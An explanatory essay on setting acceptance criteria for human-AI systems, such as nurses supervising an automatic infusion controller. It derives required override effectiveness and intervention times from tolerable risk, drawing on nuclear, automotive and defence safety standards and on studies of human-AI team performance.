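# Designing acceptance criteria for human-AI systems: comprehension, intervention time and override effectiveness in relation to mission risk

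## What is an acceptance criterion for a human-AI system?

An acceptance criterion is a pass mark that an organisation sets before a trial. It specifies the measure, the test conditions, the threshold, the required statistical confidence, and what happens if the system fails the trial. For a human-AI system, the pass mark applies to a person and an AI working together, such as a nurse and an automatic infusion pump or a driver and a car that steers itself. The organisation uses it to judge whether the two together keep mission risk within an acceptable limit. Mission risk is the likelihood and severity of harm or mission failure in one defined use of the system, so the same AI can pass for one use and fail for another.

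Nuclear engineers were testing hardware, software and personnel as one system before today's AI existed, a practice they call "integrated system validation". *Integrated System Validation* (NUREG/CR-6393), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997), explains how to review such tests. Its main requirement is that the test method support a defensible inference from the trial to performance in the working plant.

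### From "the operator can override" to a pass mark

Often, the only requirement for supervised AI is that the operator can override the system. A stop button that nobody ever reaches in time would satisfy this requirement. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq likewise argues that a clause making AI outputs "subject to human review" can be accurate even when the reviewer lacks the time, information or practical authority to reject anything. The commentary distinguishes between the control an organisation states on paper, the mechanism that makes the control work, and the evidence that it worked.

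Suppose a hospital wants an AI to adjust, on its own, the drip of a drug that raises a patient's blood pressure, while a nurse supervises. An AI failure here is a dose change that would harm the patient if nobody corrected it. The full criterion, with invented figures, might look like this.

| Part | Criterion for the infusion controller |
|---|---|
| Measure | Override effectiveness: the share of AI failures that the nurse notices and corrects in time to prevent harm |
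| Conditions | Intensive-care nurses with standard training, two simulated patients each, on a night shift, using the ward's own displays and alarms; harmful dose changes come unannounced among many correct ones |
| Threshold | At least 90%, where "in time" means that the dose is back in the safe range within 90 seconds of the first sign of trouble |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Consequence of failure | The ward keeps manual control; the developer corrects the cause; the hospital repeats the trial with new scenarios and nurses who took no part in the first |

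If the criterion leaves out the test conditions, a developer could test rested volunteers who watch one patient and know an error is coming. The criterion also needs a confidence level because a system can pass a small trial by luck. If a trial had only ten AI failures and nurses had to correct at least nine to pass, nurses whose true override effectiveness was 80% would still pass about 38% of the time, assuming the ten outcomes were independent. The confidence level is how often the procedure would correctly reject a system whose true performance is just below the threshold, so at 95% such a system would pass at most one time in twenty. O'Hara and colleagues similarly start from the hypothesis that the system's performance is not acceptable and require the data to overturn it.

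An acceptance criterion should state what happens if the system fails to meet it, because nobody negotiates this well afterwards. A team that has just scored 84% and has a launch date approaching will find reasons why 80% was enough. In a paper for *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), the proceedings of an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency workshop, the engineering company Tecnatom warned that validation could be meaningless unless someone corrects the problems it finds. It also acknowledged that cost and schedule can make problems found at the very end of a project very hard to fix. O'Hara and colleagues allow exceptions when a team cannot fully correct a deficiency, but the team must justify this and find another solution. That is sensible, but a hospital should decide in advance who may grant the exception.

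A nurse who cancelled every dose change would score 100% on the criterion in the table, so the criterion also needs a limit on overrides of correct outputs.

### What an intervention has to complete

An intervention is any act by which the operator changes what the system is doing. An override is an intervention that rejects, replaces or stops an AI output or action. Either one prevents harm only if, after a hazard appears, the operator notices it, understands it, decides what to do and acts, and the system then returns to safety. These steps closely follow the activities that O'Hara and colleagues want test scenarios to exercise: detection, diagnosis, planning, execution and feedback on whether the action worked.

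In the infusion case, a faulty sensor might report a falsely low blood pressure. The AI raises the dose, and the patient's true pressure climbs. The nurse may notice the dose change at once but not recognize the error, because the higher dose looks right to anyone who believes the reading. A nurse who does recognize the error has to choose between correcting the dose and taking over completely, then carry out that choice on the pump. Even then, the drug already in the bloodstream takes time to wear off.

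If each of the five links after the hazard succeeds 98% of the time, given that the previous one did, the whole chain succeeds about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). A system with an excellent alarm, good training and a well-placed button may therefore barely meet the threshold in the table. Recording each link separately in the trial is useful because a count of harmed patients alone doesn't show whether the alarm or the training needs fixing.

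The operator's role changes which links matter most. Some operators approve each action before the AI takes it. If the nurse had to confirm every dose change, a moment's inattention would leave the dose unchanged. The delay can also do harm, but the characteristic failure is routine approval. The Mondaq commentary describes a reviewer who may reject any output but has several hundred to clear by the end of the day. Other operators supervise an AI that acts by default, and step in when needed. In that role, a moment's inattention lets the failure through, and some of the time available to intervene has passed before the operator knows anything is wrong.

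Approval and supervision need different trials. For approval, testers can mix wrong proposals among right ones and count how many of the wrong ones the operator accepts. For supervision, they have to trigger a failure and time the operator's response. Software agents that carry out long tasks make the distinction less clear, because a person who approved the goal at the start may never have approved the tools, messages or transactions that followed.

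### Why a test of the AI alone cannot settle acceptance

Testing the AI alone can estimate how many failures the operator will face, but not how many the operator will fail to stop or how many correct outputs the operator will wrongly change. Experiments on human-AI combinations give good reason to measure these numbers rather than guess them.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older, non-generative AI. MIT Sloan's report on this research distinguishes augmentation, where the combination beats the human alone, from synergy, where it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. The researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations. Combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever of the human or the AI was better alone by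 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the result depended heavily on which was stronger, with a gain of 0.46 where the human was better and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. Malone's explanation is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

The pattern persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, an almost entirely different set of studies. Human-AI combinations again beat humans alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The shortfall rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers made only small checks. The results also varied enormously,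 and about 93% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular ward or control room.

Some of that variation may come from how much participants were able to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study gave participants a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. When participants saw the AI's explanations without feedback, the human-AI combination scored 0.31 below the better of the human or AI alone. When they had both explanations and feedback, it scored 0.30 above, though the uncertainty range for that result includes zero and no study had varied feedback experimentally. The finding is tentative, but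 it gives testers a reason to reproduce the training and feedback that operators will have on the job, whether that is a lot or none.

Medical studies differ on whether adding a clinician improves on the AI alone. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic problems. They averaged 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with an AI partner, depending on who gave an opinion first. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the pairs was not statistically significant, so the trial gives no sign that the clinicians added accuracy. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of this kind and found that clinician and AI together did not always beat the AI alone. But *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of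 texts on end-of-life care, found that health professionals rated AI drafts revised by a physician above both the physicians' own texts and the unrevised drafts. That result comes from revising drafts at leisure, which is a very different task from catching a bad dose in 90 seconds.

A human-AI system can be acceptable without synergy. The hospital needs the nurse and the controller together to stay within the risk limit, and they can do that while scoring slightly below the AI alone on average. Conversely, a pair can have higher average accuracy than either member and still miss a rare, fatal failure. Test conditions matter as much as scores, since a system that does well in controlled tests may not work in practice. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in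 clinics in Thailand.

### What the oversight is supposed to achieve

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed. The effectiveness of oversight is "assessed by the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms", which makes the definition well suited to acceptance testing. Under this definition, logged reviews and overrides do not show that oversight is effective unless harm is also reduced. The paper adds that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise the need and have enough control to act.

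They describe three increasingly demanding levels. In handover, the human takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and must be aware enough of the situation to do so safely. In error detection, the human must spot an inadequate output and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires appropriate reliance, which means the human follows the AI when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong, well enough that the pair outperforms either member alone.

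A criterion should name the level it tests, because each level needs different measures. A handover trial can use an alarm to signal the failure and measure whether the operator regains control safely. The infusion criterion tests error detection, since nothing alerts the operator to the false reading. Requiring synergy from every system would be a mistake given the evidence above, but requiring only handover would be a worse one wherever the AI can fail silently. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the person who corrects single outputs in real time from the developers who retrain a drifting system and the compliance staff who enforce rules. A simulator trial mostly tests the person who corrects outputs.

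### Where the threshold comes from

The definition specifies less harm but not how much less. O'Hara and colleagues write more generally that a measure "only describes performance; it does not evaluate performance". For nuclear control rooms, they name four bases for setting a threshold: requirement-referenced, benchmark-referenced, normative-referenced and expert-judgement-referenced.

An engineering requirement, where one exists, is the strongest ground for a criterion. It is defined as "an accepted, quantified, performance requirement", such as a plant parameter in the technical specifications or a time limit for a critical operator action. The 90 seconds in the infusion example could likewise come from pharmacology. Many measures, including workload, have no such requirement, so the method has to use the other grounds. A requirement can also be wrong or incomplete. Scott Malcolm of the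 reactor company Candu Energy argued at the OECD NEA workshop that better requirements would greatly increase confidence in the results.

A benchmark is an existing system "predefined as acceptable under the same conditions or equivalent conditions". For example, a new control room might have to keep workload no higher than at Plant X, which has a good operating record. Someone then has to measure workload at Plant X under similar conditions. At the workshop, O'Hara still considered it an open problem to decide when such a comparison is fair, given everything else that has changed in the plant, and how large a difference should cause concern. Benchmarks are also harder to apply to AI. A hospital ward that has never had an automatic controller has no override effectiveness to compare with, so the comparison has to use patient harm instead.

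Norms come from using one measure on many systems until people know what good and bad scores look like. Aerospace engineers did this with workload scales such as NASA-TLX. Developing a norm takes so much data that O'Hara and colleagues considered it a task for an industry rather than a single designer. Norms also reflect typical performance, which may not be safe enough for a particular mission.

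The passage covers expert judgement in one sentence, which describes a comparison with criteria that subject-matter experts have established. It gives no procedure for choosing the experts or settling their disagreements. O'Hara's later workshop paper for OECD NEA lists criteria for the opinions of observers and operators among the unsolved problems, and cites research in which users' preferences and actual performance were not highly correlated. Because experts are always available, their judgement is the easiest basis for a criterion to use and probably the one to distrust most when it is the only basis.

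O'Hara and colleagues expected any real validation to combine the four, because the kinds of performance differ so much. It is harder to decide how to combine the results. Malcolm insisted that the conclusion must be unambiguous, either acceptable or not acceptable. Gyrd Skraaning of the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, told the same workshop that checking scores against criteria is necessary but only a first step, and that the final judgement resembles a court weighing a body of evidence. Both can be right if failing any one criterion rules out acceptance but passing them all does not guarantee it. Each threshold therefore needs a strong justification, which the 90% in the infusion example still lacks. That figure would have to be based on how much harm the hospital is prepared to tolerate.

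## How does tolerable risk set the required level of human performance?

A hospital can calculate the 90% in the infusion example from three other numbers. The AI makes harmful dose changes at a certain rate, and the nurse fails to correct some share of them in time. Some of those uncorrected changes injure the patient. Others turn out harmless, perhaps because the patient tolerates the dose or a colleague happens to change the drip. Multiplying the three numbers gives the harm rate:

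harm rate = rate of AI failures × share not corrected × chance that an uncorrected failure causes harm

In symbols, H = F × (1 − E) × P, where E is override effectiveness. If H_max is the highest harm rate the hospital will tolerate, the lowest acceptable override effectiveness is:

E_min = 1 − H_max / (F × P)

F × P is the rate of harm that would occur if nobody supervised the AI. Dividing H_max by this rate gives the fraction of that harm the hospital will accept, and the nurse has to prevent the rest.

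Suppose the AI makes one harmful dose change per 100 patient-days, and one in ten uncorrected changes injures the patient. Without supervision, it would injure one patient per 1,000 patient-days. If the hospital tolerates one injury per 10,000 patient-days, the nurse must meet the 90% threshold for stopping harmful changes. These figures are invented, but they show how strongly the requirement depends on the AI.

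| AI failures per 100 patient-days | Required override effectiveness | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 1 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1 in 5 |
| 0.1 | None | All |

In the last row, the AI is safe enough alone, so the hospital has no safety reason to require supervision for this hazard. The 99% threshold in the first row allows the nurse to miss 1% of failures, a tenth of the share that the 90% threshold allows.

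Using averages can seriously understate risk if some failures are both harder to catch and more dangerous than others. Suppose nine in ten AI failures are obvious, nurses catch 98% of these, and 5% of the uncorrected ones cause injury. The other one in ten is subtle: nurses catch only 20% of these, and 55% of the uncorrected ones cause injury. Average override effectiveness is then just over 90% and the average chance of injury is 10%, exactly as before, so the system appears to pass. But calculating injuries separately for each kind of failure gives a total of about 4.5 per 10,000 patient-days, more than four times the limit. The hospital should therefore apply the relation to each kind of failure and add the results. The relation also leaves out the harm nurses do by cancelling correct doses.

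### Who decides what is tolerable

Someone has to set H_max by deciding how much harm is acceptable in return for the system's benefits, because the calculation cannot produce that value. Who makes the decision varies by industry.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides numerical risk guidelines for nuclear power. Its *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions* (2000) cites guideline values of one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 reactor-years. In US defence programmes, the greater the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it.

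Carmakers have more discretion. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, aims to prevent "unreasonable risk" but does not quantify it. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a review for the US road-safety regulator, suggested that a precise definition would improve such standards. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian in unusual light. According to *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022), ISO 21448 introduces an acceptance criterion, which may be a number, such as incidents per hour, or a qualitative statement. In practice, the manufacturer proposes the figure and must be able to defend it if sued.

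Whoever sets H_max should set it before seeing the trial results, for the same reason that the criterion should include the consequence of failure. They also have to decide how much of the tolerable harm the AI may cause. If the limit for overdoses from all causes is one injury per 10,000 patient-days, and other causes already account for half of that, the AI may account for only the other half, and the nurse's threshold rises from 90% to 95%.

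### How existing methods scale the demand

Established safety methods seldom write out the full relation, but most make a similar trade between consequence and human control.

Engineers using ISO 26262 rate each hazardous event, such as a car steering itself when it should not, for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, reflects how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is the likelihood that the people involved can avoid harm by reacting in time. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers can usually do so, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than 90%. The definition of C2 quoted in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* includes "other traffic participants", so a cyclist's ability to swerve in time also counts.

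The ratings combine to give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. Below A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a convenient rule: add the three class numbers, and a total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. The table below applies this rule to events that can kill.

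| Exposure | C1: at least 99% can avoid harm | C2: at least 90% | C3: fewer than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 (highest) | B | C | D |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E1 | QM | QM | A |

Adding the class numbers works because the classes rise in roughly tenfold steps. Up to 1% of drivers fail to avoid harm in C1 and up to 10% in C2, so adding class numbers roughly multiplies the probabilities. This is much the same relation as the one above, solved for a different unknown. Engineers start from what drivers can do and work out how carefully they must build the machine, while a hospital setting an acceptance criterion starts from how often the machine fails and works out what the nurse must do.

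ASIL D is reserved for the most dangerous combination of ratings. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists unintended airbag deployment and some steering and braking failures as examples. A front or rear camera outage is rated only ASIL B. An ASIL is mainly a level of design rigour, so a harm rate has to be estimated separately. *Electronic Design* contrasts ASILs with the strict failure-probability targets of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 is derived.

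The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) is still the published edition, although ISO has marked Part 3, which contains these ratings, for revision. *Road vehicles*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of that revision to October 2024. By October 2026, ISO had also put a draft of Part 5, which covers hardware, to ballot.

The US Defense Department's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012 and amended in 2023, bases the required depth of software analysis and testing on two ratings, without estimating how often people succeed. Engineers rate the severity of a possible accident from catastrophic to negligible, and they place the software in one of five categories according to how much control it leaves to people or other safeguards. Autonomous software controls dangerous hardware with no chance for anyone to detect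 a failure and step in. Semi-autonomous software leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately. In the three lower categories, a person or another system has to complete the command, the software only informs a decision, or it has no bearing on safety.

For a catastrophic hazard, semi-autonomous software gets the same scrutiny as autonomous software, including analysis of the code, even though a human has a chance to intervene. For a hazard one severity level lower, that chance reduces the required scrutiny by one level. Monkhouse describes a similar scale in an earlier edition, MIL-STD-882C, which also put fully autonomous software with no potential for intervention at the top.

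Chemical plants and refineries come closest to using the relation directly. In layer-of-protection analysis, engineers estimate how often something starts to go wrong and multiply that frequency by each independent safeguard's probability of failure. If a tank starts to overfill once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred, the tank overflows about once in 10,000 years. Analysts customarily claim no more than a tenfold risk reduction for an operator responding to an alarm. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 (second edition, 2016) sets the same limit for any safeguard that runs through the plant's ordinary control system.

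The operator earns that credit only with a clear alarm, a known procedure and enough time, and only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure started the problem. A nurse who learns about a wrong dose from the same faulty sensor that misled the AI would earn no credit. A factor of ten is an override effectiveness of 90%, so the hypothetical threshold for the infusion controller already requires as much risk reduction as process engineers normally credit to an operator. A developer who needs 99% from a supervisor is claiming ten times that reduction.

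The NRC uses risk to decide how much evidence it wants about the operator. Its staff apply the method to, for example, a proposal to replace a plant's automatic safety action with a manual one. They look at how much the change would raise the frequency of core damage, then at how much that frequency would rise if the person failed to act. For this screening the NRC allows a human error probability of up to 1.0, which means setting E to zero in the relation above and looking at F × P.

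Reviewers examine actions in the high-risk region in detail, including task analysis, staffing, training, validation and a plan for monitoring performance afterwards. In the medium-risk region, the plant still has to demonstrate that people can perform the action, for instance with a walk-through under realistic conditions. In the lowest region, reviewers only check that the action belongs there. *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (Higgins, O'Hara and colleagues, 2007) sets out the revised version of this approach, which the NRC still listed as its newest in August 2026.

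A hospital could easily apply this approach by listing the ways the infusion controller can fail, calculating the harm each failure would cause if the nurse were absent, and devoting most of its trial to the few failures that account for most of the total harm.

### When the human misses what the AI misses

A measure that is easier to find, such as how well nurses spot wrong doses in general, can replace E in the relation only if the operator is as good at catching the AI's failures as at catching any others.

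Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, relies on this assumption to argue that safety benchmarks should judge people and AI together. The paper responds to a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers considered current models unsafe because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that an imperfect AI can still be a valuable second check. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, multiplying their miss rates (20% and 30%) leaves 6% undetected. For a tired researcher who spots 50%, the AI cuts the misses from 50% to 15%.

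Multiplying the AI's miss rate by the human's gives the correct combined rate only if their errors are independent. If an AI misses 5% of hazards and a human misses 10%, then 0.5% of hazards get past both when the errors are independent. But if the human misses 40% of the hazards that the AI misses, 2% get past both, four times as many. This takes only a modest correlation between their errors, about 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Testing the human alone wouldn't reveal the correlation, because the human could miss 40% of the hazards the AI misses and about 8% of the ones it catches, and still miss 10% overall.

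With the same 40% figure, Radpour's first example would leave 12% of hazards undetected instead of 6%. If the AI missed every hazard that the researcher missed, it would add nothing. The calculation also assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning. Radpour recognises both problems, calls correlated errors the "most dangerous regime", and wants future benchmarks to measure error correlation and whether people act on the AI's prompts. Radpour still maintains that an AI's errors remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention when the AI only advises or audits, but does not measure the correlation. The paper cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That is a worthwhile gain, but it does not show that the errors are independent, because any AI that catches some of what people miss will reduce errors.

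Radpour makes a good argument for some diversity, because a language model doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift. That argument is stronger when the AI checks the human than when the human checks the AI. A supervisor often relies on the same sensors and displays as the AI, as with the falsely low blood pressure. Fog can hide a pedestrian from both the driver and the camera. A supervisor who has watched the AI perform well for weeks may also look less carefully. Monkhouse gives the example of lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car back when it drifts. A driver who needs that help has probably already lost track of the situation, so if the system fails at that moment, the driver is least able to cope.

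In practice, testers can measure E on the AI's own failures by collecting cases that the AI got wrong and showing them to operators, with the displays and AI output they would have on the job. If the hospital had assumed 90% from a general drill and nurses caught only 60% of the controller's real errors, harm would be four times the limit.

### Are the numbers too uncertain?

Many safety engineers distrust any calculation that includes a number for human reliability. Human performance varies with fatigue, training and workload, and nobody has years of failure data on nurses supervising a new AI. The required performance is also sensitive to errors in the inputs. If the unsupervised harm rate in the infusion example were three times higher than estimated, the nurse would need 97% instead of 90%, and if it were three times lower, 70% would be enough.

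van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, encountered the problem while developing a way for Dutch authorities to assess driver interfaces. They studied mode confusion, where a driver misunderstands which automated functions are active. In their example, a driver presses the wrong button, believes the car is steering itself and lets go of the wheel. The car drifts into the next lane and hits another vehicle. They concluded that they could not quantify the risk without information about the vehicle's surroundings, so they assessed only whether confusion would occur. In terms of the relation, what they lacked was mainly P, because the same mistake on an empty road may do no harm.

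Van Eikema Hommes suggests that severity could serve as the only risk measure where no statistically valid probability is available, as it does for aviation software. This avoids false precision, but severity alone is inadequate for an acceptance criterion because it can't distinguish a nurse who has 90 seconds to correct a dose from one who has five seconds.

The objection applies most strongly to predicting how reliable people will be, which an acceptance criterion doesn't require. The hospital calculates the performance it needs from nurses, then runs a trial to find out whether they achieve it. It still has to estimate F and P, and it should use the pessimistic end of each estimate, which in the example above means requiring 97%.

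Rough estimates can also be good enough for a rough decision. Monkhouse reports that the European project CAST simulated vehicle hazards and found that the results correlated with engineers' earlier desk-based ratings of controllability. In the NRC's screening, reviewers can rank human actions by the consequences of failure, without knowing how often people will fail. The NRC also considers engineering judgement and deterministic safety rules in its final decision, and states explicitly that it does not decide on numerical risk results alone.

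A developer who writes "the operator can override" and counts the hazard as controlled has assumed that overrides are close to 100% effective, without stating or defending that figure. Uncertainty about the true figure becomes a serious obstacle when a safety case depends on 99.9%, because confirming that would take about 3,000 AI failures without a single miss. A hospital that needs 99.9% should probably change the system instead.

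### When people cannot reach the required figure

Suppose the infusion controller fails ten times per 100 patient-days, so nurses need to intervene successfully in 99% of failures, but in the trial they do so in only 90%. More training may help a little. If it doesn't close the gap, the hospital has to reduce one of the other terms in the relation or add a new term.

A better AI reduces F. If it fails a tenth as often, an override effectiveness of 90% is enough, but nurses may no longer reach 90%. Monkhouse draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which observed that people are worse at monitoring an automated task than at doing it themselves. Rarer failures also give nurses less practice. If override effectiveness dropped from 90% to 50%, the tenfold reduction in failures would only halve the harm. The hospital therefore has to repeat the human trial after a major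 improvement to the AI.

An automatic fallback adds another factor to the relation. If nurses caught 90% of failures and a separate limiter on the pump stopped nine in ten of those they missed, together they would stop 99%. The same warning about dependence applies, since a limiter that reads the faulty sensor would stop very few of the failures that nurses missed.

A fallback can also keep failures within what people can control. In many cars, software compares the engine power the driver has requested with an estimate of what the engine is delivering, and limits or shuts down the engine if the two diverge dangerously. Engineers choose the limit with the driver's likely response in mind. Monkhouse quotes an example of a target they might set, in which the car must not exceed the acceleration the driver has demanded by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. For cars with a separate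 electric motor in each wheel, studies of how drivers respond led to a similar limit on uneven power, 30 kW per tonne.

The remaining option is to narrow the mission. Cruise control usually has a minimum speed, which helps limit its use to roads where drivers have space and time to react. The hospital could restrict the controller to patients with two independent blood-pressure readings, or to small dose changes. This may be the quickest solution, but it gives up some of the benefit that justified buying the AI.

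Cars that drive without an attentive driver are the extreme case, because no one can be relied on to override the system. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that the controllability rating generally rises to C3 from automation level 3, where the system does all the driving under certain conditions. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), the automated system unavoidably gets high ASIL requirements, and engineers have to reanalyse the existing parts it relies on, because those parts inherit stricter requirements than they were designed for. The vehicle also needs enough redundancy that no single fault can prevent it from reaching a safe state. All of this makes the vehicle more complex and expensive.

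Another drawback of rating everything C3 is that it treats a vehicle that can reliably pull onto the shoulder after a fault the same as one that can only stop in its lane. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026) proposed using two other kinds of evidence in place of the missing driver. Several of the team work at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary.

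Their "transferability" is the vehicle's ability to hand control to a fallback and reach a safe state before a fault becomes dangerous. It runs from T0, a seamless and fully redundant transition, to T3, no usable fallback. "Predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do, rated from P0 to P3. The rating is the worst result on four measures, including whether the vehicle's intention is clear and whether its signals match its movements. The combined controllability class is the T number plus 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3, capped at 3. A truck with a reliable but limited fallback (T1) whose movements confuse some cyclists (P2) would get C2.

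Shinde and colleagues base the transferability class on the lower confidence bound of the fallback's success rate. They also compare the designed fallback with the one that tests show is achievable, because a blocked road shoulder can prevent a well-designed fallback from working. They forbid counting the same fallback twice, once to lower the risk rating and again as the safety measure that the rating calls for. The result supplements the standard ISO 26262 rating.

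The proposal can't yet supply pass marks because it sets no numerical thresholds for its classes, leaving them to be calibrated by vehicle type and operating conditions. In ISO 26262, C2 means that at least 90% of the people involved can usually avoid harm, but C2 in the new scheme has no percentage yet and so can't be used in the risk relation.

The calculation still includes people when the truck has no driver. Under the proposal, a cyclist must be able to recognise what the truck is about to do early enough to respond before having to commit to a move. Other road users now have to react in time, although they have had no training on the system and never agreed to supervise it.

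## How much time does an operator have, and how much do they need?

The time available runs from the first sign of a hazard to the last moment when someone can still prevent harm. The time required is how long the operator and the machine together take to detect the hazard, assess it, choose a response, act and return the system to safety. If the time required is longer than the time available, the correction comes too late and counts as a missed override, as does a failure that nobody noticed.

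The time required has three parts. Recognition lasts until the operator knows that something needs correcting. Reaction lasts from then until the operator starts the correction. Machine response is the time the machine then takes to return to a safe state. In the infusion example, the dose has to be back in the safe range within 90 seconds. If the pump needs 20 seconds to get there after the nurse corrects the setting, the nurse has 70 seconds to recognize the problem and correct the setting. A trial that applied the 90-second limit but stopped the clock when the nurse corrected the setting could pass corrections that were up to 20 seconds late.

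In vehicles, the machine response can use up most of the time available. A car travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) and braking hard, at 0.7 g, needs about 66 metres to stop. If a stationary vehicle comes into view 120 metres ahead, the driver has (120 − 66) / 30 = 1.8 seconds to recognise the danger and start braking. If it comes into view 60 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time even if the driver brakes instantly.

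It can be harder to decide when the available time begins. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, distinguish two situations. In one, the operator sees the automation doing something inappropriate and takes over. Their example is a Tesla in Full Self-Driving mode that failed to merge where two lanes became one and headed for the car on its right. No alarm sounds, so some of the available time passes before the operator notices the problem. In the other, the automation stops working and hands over control. On Air France flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, at night, in a storm over the ocean. The pilots knew at once that they had control, but had to work out what was wrong from a stream of error messages.

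### Why an average is the wrong measure

Sherry and Bashatah propose that, for each hazard, the share of interventions completed too late must stay under 0.1%. They call this share the "probability of failure to complete". To assess it, the developer establishes the shortest, most likely and longest time available, then finds out how long the intervention takes across a range of scenarios.

Counting late interventions is better than comparing averages because response times are skewed. Nobody can respond in less than no time, but some people take very long. Analysts often model this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Suppose the median time required is 4 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, so that about two-thirds of interventions take between 2.4 and 6.6 seconds. The mean is then about 4.5 seconds, which looks very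 comfortable if the operator has 10 seconds. But the share that takes longer than 10 seconds is:

P(T > 10) = 1 − Φ(ln(10/4) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.83) ≈ 3.3%

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One intervention in 30 is late, which is 33 times the proposed limit of 0.1%. To meet that limit, the operator would need about 19 seconds, more than four times the mean.

The result depends heavily on how much response times vary, which the mean barely reveals.

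| Standard deviation of the logarithm (median 4 s) | Mean | Late with 10 s available | Time needed for 0.1% late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.2 s | 0.1% | 10 s |
| 0.5 | 4.5 s | 3.3% | 19 s |
| 0.7 | 5.1 s | 9.5% | 35 s |

The time available also varies. If it has a median of 10 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.3, and is independent of how fast the operator responds, the late share in the middle row rises from 3.3% to 5.8%. Assuming independence is probably optimistic, because a hazard that leaves little time may also be hard to see, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

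Averages also tend to leave out the people who never respond, because they have no response time to average. Suppose 100 nurses each face one bad dose. Eight never react, and two of the other 92 react too late. Only 2% of the nurses who react are late, but the full group fails to correct 10% of the doses in time. A trial has to count the eight who never react as failures.

Sherry and Bashatah don't derive the 0.1% limit on late corrections from a tolerable level of harm, and it would be wrong to use it for every system. It is better to set the limit as a share of the misses that the risk limit permits, because override effectiveness counts late corrections along with other misses. A hospital that needs 90% override effectiveness can allow 10% misses from all causes, so if nurses fail to notice 6% of bad doses, corrections for another 4% can come too late. A 0.1% limit would be much stricter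 than this hospital needs, but it could be too lenient for an AI that fails often, with fatal results.

A limit of 0.1%, like an override effectiveness of 99.9%, is very hard to check with people, so Sherry and Bashatah suggest simulation. An analyst breaks the procedure into steps and gives each step a range of times, based on how often the operator performs it and how good the cue is. A clearly labelled light in front of the operator is a good cue, while a step the operator has to remember unprompted has no cue. A computer runs the procedure many times, drawing each step's time at random from its range, and counts the runs that finish late.

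They propose using a language model for much of this work, and have tried Anthropic's Claude on the early stages. When Claude converted a user manual into steps, the steps lacked the most important part, the trigger for the operator to "take over immediately". That is useful to discover before a trial. Simulation is an easy way to find procedures that cannot work, but it would be a poor basis for acceptance at 0.1%, because the result depends on the rare, slow responses, which the analyst knows least about.

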